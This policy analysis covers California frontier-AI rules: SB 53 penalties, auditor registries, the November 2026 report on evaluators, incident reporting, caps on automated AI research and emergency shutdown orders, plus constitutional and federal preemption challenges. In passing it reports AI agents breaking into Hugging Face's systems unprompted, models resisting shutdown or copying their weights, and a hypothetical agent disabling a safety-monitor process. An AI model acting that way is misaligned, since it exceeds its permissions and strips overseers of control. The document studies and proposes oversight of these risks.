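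A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and a later one up to 30 percent. If the example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, had used $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost it $100 million. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would have been $20 million, twice what the developer gains by hiding an incident. But these penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that hid a harmless near miss risked an injunction but not a fine of this size.

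Newsom objected that the bill targeted all large models whatever their risk (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). In his veto message, he also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*).

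The demand for evidence was reasonable in 2024, when most of the feared harms were hypothetical, but it is a much weaker objection after the escapes of 2026. The complaint about size has held up better, and it also applies to the new recommendations, since most of them concern large developers.

### What the two auditor laws create

In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, state-approved private bodies that assess AI models or a developer's safety practices.

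The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood in July, before its final amendments. Under that version, a commission within the Business and Consumer Services Agency would write minimum compliance standards, which test whether an AI system obeys existing California law, and advanced safety standards, which test whether it does substantially better than the law requires and follows emerging best practices. Auditors specializing in the advanced standards would need state approval as independent verification organizations.

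For frontier developers, the minimum standard is likely to achieve little, because an auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 mostly checks whether a company published the right documents and kept its own promises. The advanced standards could require much more, but they are voluntary. Although the two laws together organize an auditing profession, frontier developers can choose not to use it. The July version of the bill did not require developers to hire an auditor, and breaking a standard did not by itself make a company liable.

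Several trade associations opposed even this proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards were advice or rules, and whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. The committee suggested adding staff or expert working groups, and tying the standards to that procedure. In an earlier letter against AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were probably right, but that is also a reason for the state to start qualifying auditors.

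The July version gave the agency until July 1, 2027 to set up the commission. In a September 18 executive order, Newsom told state agencies to implement both laws faster. He also gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He wanted proposals on outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, a "kill switch", and reports on incidents where developers lose control of their models.

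### Standards and evaluators in the November report

The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It is dated November 16, and Newsom released it two days later. Its recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature enacts them.

The agency's starting point is that the state should set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, rather than leaving them to each company as SB 53 does. The standards would apply during training as well as after release. Newsom's announcement describes them as rules for "all AI companies", but Wiblin's detailed and supportive account, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes standards for every large frontier AI company. The narrower version is more plausible, because a small company that sells a scheduling chatbot has no frontier model to test.

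Licensed independent verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a summary of Anadolu Agency's reporting. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer redacts the audit report before the state receives it.

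The report also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Wiblin explains that if a company could not show that it met the standards, a court could bar any further model development until it did. Missing documents would count against the company, whereas in Illinois it could still claim that an audit took place.

Evaluators still have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of the model evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report proposes addressing this by letting the state revoke the licenses of evaluators that lack independence or expertise. It also recommends that California consider assigning evaluators to developers itself.

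Assigning auditors to companies would probably do more than threatening to revoke auditors' licenses, because soft pressure on an auditor rarely leaves evidence. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports assignment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned environmental auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the plants had chosen, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to assignment alone. A California bill should therefore also include central payment and checks.

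Wiblin wants the plan to pass but concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Licensing may worsen the shortage at first by excluding some of the people now available. The report recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay evaluators, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cloud, not to training evaluators.

### Faster incident reports and records of automated research

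Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. The deadline for most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk would be 24 hours, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because a 48-hour deadline would still not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach under SB 53's current definition.

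The report also recommends extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Covering former employees is useful because they often know about past incidents and have less to fear from the company, though it can still sue them or threaten to withhold money it owes them.

A separate set of proposals concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

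The agency does not want the cap now. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, quotes that sentence and disagrees with it. The campaigners think the technology moves faster than government, so by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Waiting would let officials first learn from quarterly reports what normal use looks like. But a quarterly report can describe work that is already three months old, so a state that waits for a clear signal could easily get it late.

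A company could also get around a cap on the share of its computing power used for automated research. Wiblin warns that developers might relabel their AI research as something else. A growing developer could expand its automated research without relabeling anything. Under a 10 percent cap, a developer with a million chips could use 100,000 for automated research. If it bought another million chips, it could use 200,000 and still obey the limit. A bill should therefore require developers to report the total computing power used for automated research as well as the share, and let the state cap either one.

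### How an emergency shutdown order would work

An emergency shutdown order is an official order to stop running a model immediately because of an imminent danger. California currently has no power to issue one. The report leaves the main responsibility with the developer, which would need a tested plan for stopping its models. The plan would include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, and the developer would coordinate it with its cloud providers. Independent evaluators would look for ways the plan might fail, such as a model resisting shutdown, its weights being copied elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the shutdown controls.

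The state could step in when a developer could not or would not contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

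These limits address part of the worry about abuse. If one agent product is attacking banks, the state should suspend that product and leave the developer's chatbot running. But the limits do not determine how long an order can last while the developer waits for a judge. The example developer earns about $110 million a day, so a mistaken order that stopped all its services for a week would cost it roughly $770 million in revenue. Hospitals or banks that rely on the model would also lose access to it. A bill could make each order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The courts would have to decide whether the constitution allows such orders at all.

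A developer might also ignore an order, and a penalty like SB 53's $1 million maximum would be far too small to deter it. The penalty would have to exceed $110 million a day to outweigh the revenue, or the bill could rely on courts to punish the responsible managers for contempt.

The technical doubts about shutdown orders are harder to answer. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Testing for self-copying would reduce the chance that a model reaches such servers, but it wouldn't help with a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone may have downloaded them. A shutdown order for such a model can stop little more than the developer's own service.

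Timing also limits the power. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face only after the attack had ended, so an order could have prevented only further attacks. Even with the 24-hour deadline, officials could intervene only in incidents that last longer than a day, unless they learned of the danger from someone else.

### Where the companies and their critics stand

In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53, mainly by making developers monitor their own models. The November report goes well beyond that proposal. OpenAI does accept some outside checking. According to the Assembly committee, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, and their chief executives have called for evaluators inside every frontier company.

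In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should undergo mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others. He wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed, which is closer to an approval requirement than anything in SB 53. Anthropic's draft rules, however, would have developers hire their own evaluators and would leave licensing for governments to explore. Tino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the November report for moving the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but he did not commit Anthropic to accepting evaluators assigned by the state.

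Bullock, who defended the federal reporting rule in 2024, called the report "excellent" and "tightly focused", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article comes from the governor's office and quotes only supporters. The trade associations that opposed the auditor bills have more reason to oppose these proposals, because they would make standards and audits mandatory.

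Others may object that the plan is too narrow. It covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its proponents reply that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. The testing methods could plausibly carry over, but an expert on biological weapons would be little help in testing a hiring tool for bias.

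### A checklist for a state bill

The recommendations omit the provisions that enforcement depends on, so legislators would have to write them. The table shows one workable way to divide the new powers among existing California bodies.

| Power | What the bill must define | Responsible body | Evidence it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Loss of control, and when the developer counts as knowing about it | Office of Emergency Services | System logs and interviews with staff |
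| Binding standards | Minimum tests and security at each stage of development | SB 813's commission, with power to make rules | Unredacted frameworks and test results |
| Mandatory evaluation | Evaluators' qualifications, access and frequency of work | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Findings sent directly by the evaluator |
| Limits on automated research | AI research, and how to measure the computing power it uses | Department of Technology | Quarterly totals and data center records |
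| Emergency shutdown | Imminent danger, and failure by the developer to act | Office of Emergency Services | Results of shutdown tests and proof that the model has stopped |

The Attorney General's dispute with OpenAI shows how slowly a company can answer a subpoena. A bill should set a short deadline, such as five working days for records of a reported incident, with a daily penalty for missing it. It should also require developers to keep their agents' logs for several years, because inspectors can learn very little once the logs are deleted.

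**Penalties.** For the example developer, a daily penalty of 0.002 percent of annual revenue would be $800,000. If the developer hid an incident for 90 days under a 48-hour deadline, it would be 88 days late and owe up to $70.4 million. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be about $14 million, more than the $10 million it gains by hiding the incident. The bill should also cover developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which SB 53 exempts from penalties, and reduce the penalty for companies that report late but before being caught.

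**False reports.** SB 53 does not require personal certification. A bill could add it by making a senior executive confirm every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the developer has reported every incident it knows of. Perjury is a felony in California. Evaluators who knowingly hide a finding should face penalties in addition to losing their licenses.

New powers are of little use without staff who can read a technical report at short notice. Twenty specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $5 million. If ten large developers split this equally through a fee, each would pay $500,000, or 0.00125 percent of the example developer's revenue. The law should specify the purpose of the fee so that the money cannot be diverted in a future budget.

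### A sample clause on incidents

The following clause shows how a bill could cover losses of control that injure nobody:

> (a) A frontier developer must report a loss-of-control incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 48 hours after any of its employees or contractors has reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred, even if nobody was harmed. (b) A loss-of-control incident occurs when a frontier model, in training, testing or use and without a human instruction to do so, (1) enters a computer system without its owner's permission or (2) disables, evades or deceives a safeguard that the developer uses to contain or monitor the model. (c) A developer that misses the deadline is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 or 0.002 percent of its revenue in the preceding calendar year, whichever is greater, for each day until it reports.

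Paragraph (b)(1) clearly covers the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems without permission. OpenAI knew by July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due by July 22 at the latest. Nobody had told the agents to hack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the company had instructed them to hack, since hacking was the purpose of the test. A final bill could remove the doubt by requiring the instruction to name the target system.

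Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow computer on the company's own network. The agent switches off a program that uses a lot of memory, not knowing that the program sends data to the safety monitors. An engineer restarts it ten minutes later. The agent has entered no outside system and deceived nobody, and SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report. The sample clause does require one, because the agent disabled a safeguard without being instructed to and paragraph (b)(2) applies regardless of the agent's reasons.

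The developer should report this incident even if it could reasonably call it an ordinary software fault. A short report takes little work, and in the first 48 hours it may be impossible to tell an accident from an attempt to avoid monitoring. The main risk is that the office would receive hundreds of such reports and miss the serious ones. Legislators could let developers report incidents in a monthly list if they ended within an hour and stayed inside the company's own systems. They should not exempt these incidents altogether, because a growing number of small failures is a useful warning.

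### What needs the Legislature

The governor can speed up the registry and the commission, hire staff within existing budgets and tell agencies to prepare for new laws. Only a statute can create penalties, change SB 53's definition of an incident, force developers to accept evaluators or give officials a shutdown power.

On November 23, Governor Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he expected the next administration to finish the job if he could not, but "five, six months later".

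By December 2 the plans were less certain. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, though Newsom did not name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Lawmakers could not introduce the bills until the new session opened on December 7.

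When a law would start depends on whether it passes in a regular or a special session. An ordinary bill that passes in the 2027 regular session takes effect on January 1, 2028. Newsom prefers a special session. Under the state constitution, a law passed there normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, although CalMatters reports that it could take effect immediately. If the session ended on January 29, 2027, the 91st day would be April 30.

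To start sooner, legislators would have to pass an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but a few opponents within the party could use the threshold to demand weaker rules. The state constitution also bars an urgency statute from creating an office or changing an office's duties, so using one to set up a new regulator would invite a lawsuit. The surcharge for CalCompute could need a two-thirds vote as well, because a court might treat it as a tax. A fee that covers only the cost of licensing evaluators would be less likely to be treated as one.

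Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, is now more likely than Newsom to decide on a special session. He has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, and "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention a cap on automated AI research. That proposal may be the easiest to drop, because even the report does not call for using it yet.

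## Constitutional challenges and federal preemption of state laws

A developer can ask a court to block a state reporting law on the grounds that it violates the federal Constitution. Congress can also override the state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The main constitutional case so far concerns a California law on training data, but the judges' reasoning could also affect laws that require safety reports.

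### xAI's suit against AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers far more companies than SB 53. It also has no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the Attorney General would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

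Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued Attorney General Bonta in federal court on December 29, 2025, to challenge AB 2013. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it says reveals no secrets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to block enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continued. It argued that the law takes the company's property, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

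The property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI argued that publishing a secret destroys it, so a law that forces publication is automatically a taking. As a fallback, it argued that the law was a taking under a balancing test that considers the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI began investing in its datasets in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced AB 2013, which applies to systems released since January 2022.

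Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He agreed that xAI could sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but he found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Mondaq reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing. That makes xAI's fears look exaggerated, although it doesn't prove that xAI has no secrets to protect.

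An earlier ruling on drug prices also makes the property claim harder to win. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report price information to a state agency. The agency can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court applied the balancing test and found that no factor supported the manufacturers. By their trade association's count, they had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and the agency had published none.

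xAI replies that AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything confidential, which is a real difference from Oregon's law. SB 53 does let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, so the same claim against SB 53 would be weaker.

In its free speech challenge, xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors could use the technical details. It also accused California of trying to influence what xAI's models say by targeting their training data. California replied that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" because buyers need the facts to compare products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the training data summary to an ingredient label.

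The judge mostly agreed with the state. In extracts published in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could use the information. He found nothing in the law aimed at the content of models' output. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, because evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. He rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that the law lists the required topics and that xAI itself used the word "dataset", which it had called unclear, without difficulty.

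xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of the company's arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. AB 2013 therefore remains in force, but no court has finally decided whether it is constitutional.

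The appeal matters to frontier developers mainly because of the legal test the judges choose. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there would read them closely.

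### The tests for compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

- Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Most laws fail.
- Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts often use this test for commercial speech, which roughly means speech about a product or transaction.
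- Under *Zauderer*, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs, since this kept clients from being misled and burdened him little.

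*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows how narrow that test can be. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court did not question the legality of familiar health and safety warnings about products.

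The law challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to an AI reporting mandate. California required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state argued in *X v Bonta AG's Answering Brief* (2024) that these disclosures were uncontroversial and described the terms of the companies' services. The Ninth Circuit thought the reports would force companies to take positions on contested political questions, so it applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those provisions.

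The Ninth Circuit took a more favorable view of reports to agencies in the Oregon drug case. It noted that modern government depends on such reports, including tax filings and the injury reports that medical device makers send to the FDA. The court saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to them, but it decided the case by finding that the drug price reports were commercial speech. It held that Oregon's law satisfied intermediate scrutiny.

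On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in ruling on two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions by suppliers and customers or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. The risk assessments required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

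That decision is preliminary and could still be overturned. The judges split 2–1, and Judge Bennett would also have blocked the emissions reports, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). One judge also dissented in part in the Oregon case. The Supreme Court could adopt the dissenters' narrower view of commercial speech.

### An incident report, a framework and an opinion

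Suppose a state requires a developer to send an agency a confidential report after an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The report has to give the date, what the agent did and which systems it reached. This is the safest of the three duties because the developer states facts about its own conduct, doesn't have to address the public and takes no political position. The report closely resembles the medical device reports that the Ninth Circuit treated as routine.

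The state could still face an argument over whether the report is commercial speech. Customers do not see a confidential report about an unreleased model, whereas xAI's customers can read its data summary. But even if a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have a strong interest in stopping an attack and few other ways to learn of one. The state should ask developers for facts and leave the legal classification to officials. SB 53 requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies, which involves a small amount of judgment that a checkbox form could mostly remove.

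A requirement to publish a risk framework is harder to defend because the developer has to address the public in its own name. That calls for strict scrutiny unless the framework counts as commercial speech. California can argue that it does, because a framework describes how a company tests and secures a product on sale, much as Oregon's reports described prices. SB 53 is also easier to defend because it lets each company choose its methods. The state has a strong case for asking which tests a developer runs and who can access its model weights, but a weaker one for asking how the developer thinks about distant catastrophes.

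A law that required a developer to publish its opinion on how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because that opinion, like the climate risk reports, is a prediction about a contested subject. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state could answer that these assessments often rest on tests of the company's own model, while climate reports involve guesses about future legislation and reputational harm. This is a good distinction, but it supports requiring developers to publish test results more than it supports requiring them to publish the conclusions they draw from those results.

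Requiring a company to state an opinion may violate the First Amendment even if the opinion stays confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies assess, in confidential reports, whether their services exposed children to harmful material. SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use could face a similar challenge.

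A law would be safer from a First Amendment challenge if it required developers to run specified tests and report the results. Running a test is conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech, and a test result is a fact. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about risk. Applied to AI, that reasoning would encourage states to set binding safety standards instead of requiring disclosure, which most developers prefer.

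### Models trained in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the leading modern case. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if it has large effects outside the state. It dismissed the producers' challenge because California treated local and out-of-state farmers alike and companies normally have to obey the laws of each state where they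 sell.

The producers also relied on an older test, under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Their claim failed, but six of the nine justices kept that test in some form. A developer with evidence of the actual costs could therefore still use it.

If California required a safety report for every frontier model offered to Californians, including one trained in Texas, *Ross* would strongly support the requirement. The rule would apply to products sold in the state, treat California and Texas developers alike, and cost little compared with training the model. A California law would be much more vulnerable to challenge if it forbade a Texas company to train, without the state's permission, a model that the company never offered in California, because the law would regulate conduct with almost no connection to the state.

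Other challenges have made limited progress. More than two dozen states backed the suit against California's climate laws, arguing that California was setting policy for the whole country, according to Legal Newsline's *Court puts half of CA biz emissions reporting regime on hold*. But the district court narrowed that case to the First Amendment claim, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) reports. In Oregon, the district court declined to rule for either side on the drug makers' commerce claim without further proceedings.

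### Emergency orders and inspections

The shutdown power proposed in California's November report raises a due process problem. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy rotten poultry before hearing from the warehouse that stored it, and in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it upheld orders to stop dangerous mining immediately.

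The hearing must then follow soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but objected that state law did not assure him a prompt hearing, so he could have served the whole suspension before getting one.

A shutdown could cost the example developer about $110 million a day, which gives it an unusually strong claim to a prompt hearing. A bill should therefore require a hearing automatically, perhaps within three days, even if the developer has not gone to court. At the hearing, the state should have to prove that the danger continues. Officials should record their evidence when they issue the order so that a judge can review it. An order that stopped a model nationwide would also invite a challenge under the Commerce Clause, though California's position is stronger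 if the developer runs the model from California.

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers inspections of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can issue the warrant without evidence of a crime if the company was chosen under a neutral inspection plan, such as one visit a year to every large developer.

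A company that receives a demand for records must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review it before facing a penalty for refusing. The Supreme Court required this in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about a law that let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot. A five-day deadline for incident logs would probably be acceptable if the developer could challenge the demand before a judge within those five days.

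Exceptions exist for emergencies and for a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms. The Court refused to add hotels to that list despite their many licensing rules, so it is unlikely to add AI developers, who have faced far fewer rules.

### How Washington can displace a state law

A state law that satisfies all these limits must still give way to valid federal law. The federal government has four main ways to displace or discourage state rules.

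| Method | What it needs | Effect on the state law |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | A statute that expressly overrides state laws, fully occupies the subject or conflicts with them | Unenforceable as far as the federal statute reaches |
| Federal regulation | An agency acting within power that Congress gave it | Unenforceable where the regulation validly displaces it |
| Litigation | A constitutional provision or federal law that the state law already violates | In force until a judge blocks it |
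| Conditions on funding | A clear condition that Congress authorized and that relates to the program | Still in force, but the state may lose money |

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the table omits it. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and a president's instructions to his own agencies are neither. President George W. Bush once directed state courts to follow an international court's judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. A president can displace state law when Congress has delegated that power to him, but no statute gives him general authority over AI developers. The Defense Production Act lets him demand information from them, but it would be a poor basis for canceling a state's demand for similar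 information.

### The December 2025 order

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 tries to get federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national AI disclosure standard that would override state rules, and told the FTC to explain when federal consumer protection law displaces them.

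The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April it joined another xAI lawsuit, against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be little use against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. The Commerce Department's deadline passed in March without a published list, which also delayed the FCC because its deadline depended on the list. The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three states' frontier AI laws by December 2026.

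The FCC would have trouble justifying a national standard. Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, which do not include training an AI model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency had given up the authority it would have needed. The FTC's planned policy statement would have even less force because it would not be a binding regulation.

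The order's threat to withhold broadband money is more practical. Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband program in 2021, and California's share is almost $1.9 billion. The order targets only money left over after states build their networks. States can object that Congress never authorized tying this money to their AI laws. They might win, but a governor who needs the money next year may not want to wait for a court ruling.

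In March 2026 the White House also published a legislative framework recommending that Congress set a national standard to override state laws that unduly burden AI. States would be barred from regulating AI development but would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. If Congress enacted the ban on regulating development, SB 53's rules on testing and safety frameworks would be clearly vulnerable to preemption, while Bonta's suit under the Unfair Competition Law would have a better chance of surviving.

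Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill later that year, but that also failed. No moratorium appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

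### The argument over a national standard

The national reach of frontier AI is a better argument for preemption than the cost of filling in three similar forms. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and its worst risks involve foreign attackers, weapons and national infrastructure. Federal agencies hold classified information about these threats that California's emergency office may never see. Without a federal rule, voters in Texas or Ohio may also have to live with a standard set by California legislators they cannot vote out.

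States reply that Congress has had years to write such a standard and has not. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the House moratorium in 2025. Many of them accept a federal role, as Bonta and his colleagues showed in their September 2026 letter to Congress. They mainly worry that Congress might take away state powers without replacing them with anything comparable. They would prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed.

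The states have the better case as long as there is no federal reporting duty. A moratorium in 2026 would have removed the country's only standing incident reporting duties for frontier developers, and no federal agency would have received the reports instead. Once a federal agency receives prompt incident reports and can penalize developers that fail to report, a second report to California will add much less. SB 53 already allows a comparable federal rule to take its place, so Congress could reduce duplicate filing without preempting state law.

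## Federal bills and voluntary agreements of 2026

Congress has so far left frontier AI reporting to the states. Its members proposed several reporting requirements in 2026, but none had passed by early December. President Trump issued an executive order in June and reached an accord with six companies in September, both of which are voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It directs the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST to build a classified set of tests for determining which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes them as tests of advanced cyber capabilities.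 A capability test should stay useful longer than a compute threshold. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might not be covered if its cyber capabilities were mediocre.

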